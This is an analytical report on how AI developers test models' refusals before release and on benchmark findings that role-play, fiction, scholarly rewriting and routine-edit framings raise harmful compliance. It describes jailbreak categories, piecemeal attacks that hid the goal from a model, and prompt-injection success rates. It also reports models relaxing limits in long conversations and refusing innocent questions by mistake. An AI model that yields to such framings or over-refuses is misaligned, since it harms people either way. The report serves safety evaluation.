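# Pre-release misuse tests and how role-play and fictional framings change refusals

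## What is a refusal test, and what could it predict?

A refusal test measures how often a language model declines requests that its developer does not want it to fulfil. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to text with text. A model that can draft a speech for a local candidate can also draft a false story about the candidate's opponent, or letters from voters who do not exist. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, test them before release, and publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. System cards often include the refusal rate, which is the share of test requests that the model declined. This rate may not reliably predict what people later obtain from the model, because people with a dishonest purpose rarely have a reason to reveal it.

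### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse in a round of training that follows their initial training on large amounts of text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. The model is first trained on example requests paired with the answers it should give (supervised fine-tuning). Then it writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning). For earlier models such as o3, the score on safety-related requests depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

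The wording of a request can change whether a model refuses it. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the request that read like a neutral calculation and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan.

Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a handbook on this kind of training, notes that several prominent models of 2023 refused innocent questions because of single words such as "kill". According to Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the harmful requests in the training examples also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to associate both the harmful content and these phrases with refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute mistaken refusals partly to the stock apology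 in the example answers. When they trained models only on the explanation of why a request was harmful, mistaken refusals fell and safety stayed about the same. Both papers concern harmless requests, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that models are more likely to answer a harmful request that lacks the usual cues.

With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from whether the request is harmful to whether the answer is safe. The reward became the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer gets no reward and an unhelpful one gets little. The model can therefore score well by giving a general overview without the operational detail. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model supplies the harmful content. A partial answer may count as neither a refusal nor compliance, so the refusal rate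 and the compliance rate no longer have to add up to 100%.

### Red-teaming and the parts of a refusal test

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The red team may be people or other AI systems. Much of its work is searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get content the model was trained to refuse. Testers may also examine a helpful-only model, a version without safety training, to learn what the model could do if it never refused.

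A red team can change its approach as it goes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this as the key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks, which put the same fixed tasks to every model. But a red team's findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of testing they do, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

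Refusal testing is the part of misuse testing that lends itself to automation, according to the *Best Practice Document* (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. A refusal test needs a set of prompts, a model, a grader and a score. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes one with 600 prompts about elections. Half are harmful, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The score counts appropriate responses to both halves, so a model that refused everything would get 50%.

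Anthropic also runs a multi-turn test, in which a harmful aim may emerge over several messages. Its simulated users imitate an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to shape public opinion, usually by people who hide their involvement. Most tests are simpler. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single exchanges and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates.

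The result of a refusal test depends on the grader, which is usually another language model with a written rubric. Rubrics differ in what they count as a failure: any answer, an answer that raises an ethical concern, or only an answer with specific harmful details. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five public benchmarks into prompts and graders and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, so the graders judged identical answers. On one prompt set, the share of answers marked unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97% depending on the grader. The 97% came from a grader that treats nearly any answer as unsafe, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell exclude that grader when they compare models. The other four graders marked between 12% and 45% of the answers unsafe.

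How closely the benchmarks agree also depends on the subject. On fraud, they ranked the models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the identical order). On political campaigning, the figure was 0.37. The choice of benchmark therefore matters a good deal when a developer tests election-related content.

Some prompt sets have also become so easy that they no longer separate one model from another. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard of 81 models. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, still showed differences between models. It contains both direct requests and requests embedded in a longer scenario. Models' tendencies to pass the two kinds of request correlated at 0.785, but a statistical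 model that kept the two separate predicted unseen results slightly better than one that merged them. Stewart and colleagues do not go as far as calling these two distinct traits, but a good score on direct requests seems to provide some, but incomplete, evidence of how a model will handle requests embedded in a scenario.

The model tested is also not always the same as the product people use. A product has system-level safeguards, which are protections around the model such as the provider's standing instructions, classifiers that look for abuse, and account monitoring. Some models also detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

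### Five groups of framings

A request consists of the content wanted and the framing, which is everything else, including the role assigned to the model, the story, the stated purpose, the audience and the format. A letter asking a town council for longer library hours can stand in for the harmful content.

| Framing | What surrounds the content | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing; the user asks openly | The user asks for the letter |
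| Role-play | A character or profession for the model to adopt | The model is to write as a retired librarian |
| Fiction | A story, script, game or imagined world | A character in a short story reads the letter aloud |
| Professional or research pretext | A reason that the user gives for asking | The user teaches rhetoric and wants a specimen for class |
| Ordinary editorial task | A routine job on a text | The user supplies a draft and wants it shorter, or in Spanish |

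Five such requests for the same letter are matched prompts, which are versions of a request that differ only in the feature under study. Because the content stays the same, a tester can attribute a change in the refusal rate to the framing.

Role-play and the professional pretext are easy to confuse because both may involve a profession. In role-play, the user asks the model to take on the profession, while in the pretext the user claims to have it or to need the answer for professional purposes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, groups role-play, fiction and the research pretext as categories within one family of impersonation and fictional scenarios. Real requests can mix these framings, as when a user asks the model to play a character in a story. Anyone counting framings needs a consistent rule for classifying such requests.

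The editorial task differs because it can be a sincere request rather than a disguise. Many people use chatbots to shorten, translate and rewrite text, and someone who already has a misleading text may simply want it to read better. Their request may contain no story or false identity for a tester to notice.

### Three quantities that share a name

People speak of how "safe" a model is and may mean any of three numbers.

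The score on a test set is the share of a particular list of prompts on which the model's response met a particular grader's criteria. It predicts behavior on other requests only to the extent that they resemble those prompts. Even if 300 prompts drawn at random from a population of requests produce no failures, the true failure rate in that population could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Most test prompts are not drawn at random from any population, so even this bound may not apply to real use.

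The chance that a determined user succeeds is another matter, since such a user does not stop at one refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so that each prompt has some probability of producing the harmful content, often a small one. If the attempts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them works is

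1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%. The same formula applies to a large population of users who each try once, which is why Jones and colleagues worry about scale. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

The deployment rate is how often a kind of harmful output occurs in real use, usually per 100,000 conversations. It depends on both the model and what people ask for, and it can vary independently of a test score. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both numbers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the deployment rate counted per 100,000 answers. Two categories at opposite ends of the test results had similar deployment rates. For non-violent wrongdoing,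 the model gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of a set of difficult test prompts, and the deployment rate was 11.4. For violence, the test figure was 16.9% and the deployment rate was 13.7.

### From a test score to a deployment rate

Yu and colleagues propose correcting raw refusal rates by multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but the second kind was nearly three times as common in a public collection of real conversations. The corrected estimates are roughly 1 unsafe response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity.

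The correction takes the refusal rate from the test and applies it to real requests, as if people in both places asked in the same way. If framing affects refusal, the rate has to be split up by framing first:

compliance rate on real harmful requests = the sum, over all framings, of (share of requests with that framing) × (compliance rate under that framing)

deployment rate = (compliance rate on real harmful requests) × (share of all conversations that are harmful requests)

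The first line is a weighted average. It works if every request belongs to exactly one framing and a single grader judges them all by the same standard of harm. The second line assumes that each conversation contains at most one harmful request, and it leaves out harmful output that nobody asked for.

An invented example shows how far a model's refusal rate in a test can differ from its rate in real use. Suppose a developer tests a model only on plain requests, and it refuses 99% of them and complies with the rest. Suppose also that real harmful requests arrive in the following mix, which leaves out role-play and professional pretexts to keep the calculation short.

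| Framing (invented figures) | Share of real harmful requests | Compliance rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary editorial task | 40% | 30% | 12.0% |
| Fiction | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| All harmful requests | 100% | | 16.4% |

The model complies with 16.4% of the harmful requests it receives in deployment. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, that is 10 per 100,000, and the deployment rate is 16.4% of 10, or 1.64 per 100,000 conversations. The same model refuses 99% of the test requests, complies with about one in six real harmful requests, and produces harmful content in fewer than two of every 100,000 conversations.

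A user who tries the same request once in each of the three framings would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80) if the attempts were independent. They probably are not, because a model that refuses a request in one framing is more likely to refuse it in another, so the true chance is probably lower.

In this example, eliminating every failure on plain requests would raise the test score to 100% but lower real compliance only from 16.4% to 16.0%. Halving compliance on editorial tasks would lower real compliance to 10.4% without changing the test score. The test can predict the 1% in the first row, provided that its prompts resemble the plain requests people make and its grader applies the same standard, but the other rows need separate tests.

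The shares in the second column are harder to estimate because they depend on users, who adapt. If half of the people who make plain requests learn from the refusals and switch to editorial tasks, the mix becomes 20% plain, 60% editorial and 20% fiction. Compliance then rises to 22.2%, even though the model and its 99% test score have not changed.

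## What do AI companies test before release, and what do they report?

Anthropic uses single prompts, simulated conversations and whole influence campaigns that Claude must run by itself to test how Claude handles election misuse. Claude does worst in the conversations, where the user reveals their aim gradually. OpenAI, Google and xAI also test for misuse, but they divide their tests differently, which makes it hard to compare companies.

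### Anthropic's election tests of April 2026

Anthropic's single-prompt test uses 600 harmful and legitimate election prompts, modeled on how people talk to Claude about elections. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which amounts to about one error. The score combines both kinds of prompt, so readers cannot tell from it whether Sonnet wrote something harmful or refused something legitimate.

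To test how its models handle influence operations, Anthropic simulated conversations that follow the step-by-step tactics of people who use fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%.

So a model with a perfect score on single prompts failed in about one conversation in 17. The single-prompt score therefore can't replace a test of conversations, but these results don't show why the model did worse. The conversations cover influence operations in general, not only elections. The model also gives several answers in each conversation, so it has more chances to fail. If a conversation had ten answers, each with an independent 99.4% chance of being appropriate, all ten would be appropriate only 94% of the time. The lower score could come from the gradual approach, the extra chances to fail,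 the harder subject or a stricter rubric. To separate these causes, a tester would need matched prompts that make the same request once openly and once spread over a conversation. The April results include no such comparison.

Before launching Opus 4.7 and another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports scores as the average share of 70 success criteria that the model completed per scenario. The trained version of Mythos Preview refused both scenarios from the start and scored near 0%. Among the versions without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged they would still need substantial human direction.

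The campaign was the most ambitious of the three tasks, but the trained models refused nearly all of it. This is probably because the instructions plainly violated Anthropic's rules from the first message, while a simulated user in a conversation can reveal the purpose gradually. That would fit the idea that models refuse mainly when the harmful aim is visible, but the evidence is only suggestive because the tests used different tasks and grading.

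### Harmful requests in the September 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model under two names. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is a version for vetted customers with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran most of its harmful-request tests both through its developer interface with no standing instructions and with its claude.ai chatbot's instructions. Neither setup included the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

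The single harmful prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so both refusals and safe redirections pass. Without standing instructions, the new model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the prompts, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5. With the claude.ai instructions, the new model's figure was 99.53%. It refused none of the legitimate prompts on the same subjects.

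Most of the gap between the new model and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The new model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

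The overall rate is a poor guide to any single kind of misuse. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, a fall of ten percentage points on disinformation alone would lower the overall rate by only about 0.6 points.

In Anthropic's test conversations, policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own rubric, so Anthropic advises against comparing scores across areas.

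The September card also introduced a new set of influence-operation conversations, replacing Anthropic's previous set. The new set has 16 scenarios, each used for ten conversations. The simulated users want help with things like networks of invented citizens for live platforms, state-aligned narratives adapted for new audiences, or profiles of dissidents and activists. They reveal their deceptive intent in stages. Some of their requests look like ordinary work, such as editing copy, classifying posts, structuring data or debugging code. Partial help toward a harmful outcome now counts as a failure.

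This adds ordinary editorial tasks to the pre-release tests. It also means that scores under the new scenarios and grading rules can't be compared with April's 94% and 90%. Comparisons within the September card are safer, since Anthropic shows earlier models alongside the new one. Anthropic describes the new model's results across the conversation tests as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

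Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. They found that in the influence-operation conversations, the model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. This is a sensible limit, although someone who got the schedule and histories elsewhere could still use the messaging.

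The experts noted that in long conversations, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In its card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns sooner than its predecessors, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work on it. The September findings suggest that such gains do not automatically carry over from one model to the next.

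### Single prompts and conversations compared

For three subjects, Anthropic published exact figures for both single prompts and conversations. These are the results for the new model without standing instructions:

| Subject | Single prompts: harmless responses | Conversations: appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 99.67% (± 0.66) | 90% (± 5) |
| Child safety | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 84% (± 6) |
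| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 60% (± 14) |

Scores evidently fall from single prompts to conversations in areas other than elections too. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the rubrics differ and because self-harm conversations usually test how the model treats a person in distress, which has little to do with catching a deceptive user.

A score of 99.67% on the 300 harmful election prompts means one failure. The four other recent Claude models in the comparison had none, so this test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. The election conversations also barely separate the five models, which scored from 88% to 93% with margins of error of four to six points. The claude.ai instructions made no clear difference. Anthropic had introduced these conversations with Opus 5, which produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Claude Opus 4.8.

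Two transcripts show what a pass or a failure can look like. In one, the user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model engaged with the scene but withheld the script of the call, explaining that it would work just as well outside the story. In the other, the user asked for a roster of supporters with invented identities and kept reframing the request. The model refused each time, but while refusing it described how someone could construct such a roster. Anthropic acknowledges that this description could itself make the task easier. Whether such an answer passes depends on the grader's rubric.

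### The influence-campaign test and its "inconclusive" result

The campaign test measures capability, so Anthropic runs it on a helpful-only model. The test is relevant to two thresholds in the company's compliance framework. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that normally requires several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive influence operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, the model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their knowing.

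The test puts the model in a simulated environment with several social media platforms. It has tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track the results over a campaign of several weeks. The environment bans accounts and limits activity, as real platforms do, which tests whether the model can adapt. In one scenario, the model must depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it must find demographic divisions within a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level, out of 32 points.

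| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model performed at or near the highest level the simulation can measure, so the test no longer clearly distinguishes levels of ability around the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the campaign's targets, but Tier 2 depends in part on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last.

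A score ceiling hides differences among strong models, but a score near it is not evidence that a model is weak. The simulated targets are a more serious problem, because real people could be harder or easier to persuade than Claude's imitations of them. The "inconclusive" result is therefore not reassuring. The test supports the conclusion that the model can handle the operational side of a campaign, but the effect on a real audience remains unknown.

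The fully trained models refused the campaign tasks, as they had in April. Anthropic explains that both scenarios clearly violate its usage policy. The refusals are evidence of how the models respond when a user openly shares the whole plan. The new influence-operation conversations come closer to testing a different case, in which a user asks for the parts of a campaign one at a time, as separate and innocent-looking jobs.

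Outside testers tried this piecemeal approach on Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity. In ten sessions, they never showed the model the target or the overall objective, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. Even so, the sessions show that stating a request's purpose can determine whether the safeguards block it.

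Models do not always refuse visibly harmful tasks either. In another test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, creating and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Without further protections, the model refused 96 of them (85.71%). Opus 5 had refused 93.75%.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. A static test reuses a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Challenging prompts are difficult by design, so a model's failure rate on them does not estimate its failure rate in average traffic, as the GPT-5.4 figures from Williams and colleagues show.

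OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is more robust to jailbreaks over longer interactions too, based on offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. But OpenAI had put particular effort into protections against harmful cyber actions, so a separate test would be needed to show whether Astra improved as much on requests for fake campaign material.

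A high score on a fixed set of jailbreaks may also reflect the choice of jailbreaks more than the model's robustness. Anthropic warns of this in its September card, in connection with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on and no extra protections, 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against the same model in the same scenarios rose to 19.47%. Gray Swan had optimized both attackers on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage that real attackers typically lack, so neither figure estimates real-world risk, but the comparison shows how strongly a robustness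 score depends on the attacker.

OpenAI may be moving away from fixed sets of test prompts. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, lists multi-turn jailbreak tests but no static ones.

A model's refusal score can also change within days while it is still being tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the system-level biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had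 refused throughout.

In this case, outside testing led to improvements in the model before its release on November 17. But once a developer has changed a model in response to a test, a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence of how the model handles related requests. Testing it with new prompts written after the change would show whether the improvement extends beyond the original test.

OpenAI's alignment tests check whether the model itself behaves as intended. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same reasoning applies to misuse tests, since a user can change the setting by inventing a story.

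xAI organizes its tests around broad risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and it assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI tested the single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. A score from one mode may not hold in the other. Google (2026) combines large-scale evaluations with red-teaming of both its models and its finished products. Testing the product as well as the model is a useful addition, because it brings in the safety filters and conditional instructions that Google places around the model.

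The November cards keep much the same divisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and his outline again has sections on harmlessness and malicious influence campaigns. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists safety training and jailbreak robustness for OpenAI's next model.

### Do the cards report results by framing?

Anthropic's September card breaks down misuse scores by single prompts and conversations, by policy area, and by whether the model had standing instructions, but not by framing. For example, it gives the rate at which Claude handled election conversations appropriately, but not the rate when the user presented the request as fiction, research or a routine edit. The headings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also name types of test, such as static and multi-turn jailbreaks, but no framings.

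Anthropic's policy experts commented that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. In conversations about violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. In some child-safety conversations, it accepted an academic or protective purpose and gave specific detail about grooming tactics, though Anthropic notes that protective literature contains the same level of detail. The company had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5.

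These comments are the card's most direct evidence on whether framing changes Claude's behavior, but they include no rates. Anthropic says the patterns were not pervasive, which could mean one conversation in a hundred or one in ten. Without a rate, nobody outside the company can fill in the separate rows needed to estimate real compliance.

Anthropic could probably label many of its conversations by framing, since its experts already specify each simulated user's persona and tactics, but precise results would need a larger test. If the 160 influence-operation conversations were divided evenly among five framings, each framing would have 32. A score of 90% on 32 independent conversations has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The true margin would be wider, because ten conversations from one scenario are not really independent. A margin of three points would require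 nearly 400 independent conversations for each framing, or about 1,900 in all.

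## How much do role-play, fiction and other framings change refusal rates?

The system cards don't include refusal rates by framing, but outside researchers have measured some. In one benchmark, rewriting harmful requests as literary or scholarly tasks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 50 percentage points. Other framings had no effect, and a few made models refuse more. The effect depends heavily on the model and what the user wants.

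### What matched prompts control for

Models refuse some subjects far more often than others, even when users ask plainly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On plain requests, the models gave unsafe answers about violent crimes 1.6% of the time and unsafe answers involving sexual content 20.3% of the time. A tester who compared plain requests about violence with short stories about sex could therefore find a gap of almost 19 percentage points and attribute it to fiction, even if fiction had no effect. Differences in grading can also be mistaken for an effect of framing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's graders disagreed widely about identical answers, so a plain-request score from one benchmark and a role-play score from another may differ only because of the grading.

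Matched prompts remove both problems. Maple and colleagues sent each request to a model plainly, then wrapped the same request in a jailbreak and sent it again with the same settings. The same grader judged both answers by the same standard. The result is a "resilience gap":

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to jailbreak requests

A positive gap means that the model was less safe under attack.

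With this design, researchers still can't tell whether a role-play weakens the refusal of harmful requests in particular or changes how the model treats every request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) addresses this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammar and output format. It presents both requests with and without the role-play, which makes four prompts per pair. If the model refuses the harmless request only inside the role-play, it is reacting to the role-play itself.

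The same analysis includes only harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, because role-play can only reverse an existing refusal. In comparisons between models, losing few refusals to role-play doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust, since a model that already answers nearly every plain request has few refusals to lose.

Even a well-matched test may not show which part of a framing changed the refusal rate. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that they refused a sensitive task much less often with either of two personas than with none. Both personas included character traits, so the drop could have come from the traits or simply from having a role. Separating the two would require testing a persona without traits, such as a bare name.

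### Role-play and literary rewriting in two benchmarks

Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and report results for 11 jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without a jailbreak to an average of 18.7% with one, but the rate varied widely by type of jailbreak. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and embedding requests in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Rates for the other reported categories, such as encoding the text or telling the model to ignore its rules, were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

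So a role or a format had a much larger effect than a disguised spelling. It is unclear how much of the 35.7% is due to role-play alone, because the benchmark puts role-play and templates in one category and its designers keep the exact jailbreaks secret. They also left "Content Framing & Deception" out of the results because the grader could not handle it properly. Judging by its name, this category may be close to the pretexts real users give.

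The absolute rates do not estimate rates in ordinary use, because Maple and colleagues chose requests that had produced unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models. Among these, they favored requests that most models handled safely. They also chose the jailbreak settings that worked best in preliminary trials.

The grader is another weak point. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers unsafe even if all of them were safe, but it marked fewer than 19%. The answers in the human check were probably harder to grade than the benchmark's answers as a whole, so readers cannot use these error rates to correct the results.

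The gap also varied by model, averaging about 21 points for the three smaller ones. Three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the grader may have missed harmful content in unusual answers. Testing harmless requests with the same jailbreaks would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that refuses because of the jailbreak's wording should refuse the harmless requests too.

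In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, another MLCommons benchmark, and had a model rewrite them as narrative, literary and scholarly tasks with the same harmful aim. Maple and colleagues' test also used requests from AILuminate. Across 31 models, the original requests produced unsafe answers 3.8% of the time. The rewritten requests produced unsafe answers 55.1% of the time overall, and between 36.8% and 64.7% depending on the style.

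This is strong evidence that a low failure rate on plain requests can rise when the requests are written in a different style. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because every rewritten request also gave the model a demanding text-analysis task. The model may have answered because of the story, the unfamiliar language or the distraction of the task. A cleaner test of fiction would put the request into a simple story and change nothing else.

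The two benchmarks used different models, jailbreaks and graders, so there is no single explanation for why one found a rise of about 8 points and the other about 51. But the results for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, suggest that resistance to one set of framings may not carry over to another. Its models had the largest rise in the humanities benchmark, 72.5 points, although Kimi K2.6 became slightly safer under Maple and colleagues' jailbreaks. Anthropic's models had the smallest rise in the humanities benchmark, 14 points, and gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewritten requests, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's models and more than 65% for those of several other developers.

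Both benchmarks also allow a comparison between kinds of misuse. In Maple and colleagues' test, the subjects that models handled best when asked plainly tended to suffer most:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, jailbreak | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | +14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | +11.6 |
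| Defamation | 11.5% | 19.7% | +8.3 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | +4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

This pattern arises partly because refusals cannot fall much in a subject that had few to begin with. Still, the rates across all 11 subjects ranged over almost 19 points for plain requests and only 8 for jailbreaks. A developer who used plain requests to decide which subjects needed no further work could easily choose the wrong ones. In the humanities benchmark, advice about elections had the highest rate of unsafe answers after rewriting, at 69.0%.

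### Seven framings for a misleading argument

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of framings for political rhetoric. It asks models to deflect a claim with a fallacy instead of answering it. The three fallacies are whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) and the red herring (changing the subject). The 80 claims range from plain facts, such as Argentina's victory in the 2022 World Cup, to contested policies and obvious falsehoods. Kanke sent every combination of claim and prompt to each of four models five times and collected nearly 24,000 answers.

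| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The user mentions running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| The model is a debate coach giving examples to students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The user states an intention to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
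| The model chooses among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Deflection with no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a political campaign mentioned | 72.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Refusal rates by framing.*

A tester could report that GPT-5.5 refused 0% of 80 claims by using the coaching framing, or 100% of the same claims by using the political framing. Claude's refusal rate varied nearly as much. DeepSeek and Grok refused almost nothing, so the coaching framing could hardly lower their rates. They refused barely more often when the user announced an intention to manipulate.

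The political result is easier to interpret than the coaching one because the political framing adds only a statement about a campaign to the direct request. That statement very probably caused the rise in refusals in Claude and GPT. Context that a real campaign worker might honestly give can therefore make a model less willing to help.

The coaching framing gives the model a role, supplies an educational purpose and asks for an example. Kanke warns that the framings "jointly vary role, output format, target naming, and stated intent". The fall to nearly zero therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes. To find out what the role contributes, a tester could try versions that remove only the coach or only the students.

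Averages across the three fallacies also combine very different results. When asked directly, Claude refused 96.5% of requests for an ad hominem attack, 14.8% for whataboutism and 1.5% for a red herring. GPT-5.5 showed a similar split. Only the ad hominem requests named an opponent, who was fictional, so the models may have been protecting a named target rather than objecting to the fallacy.

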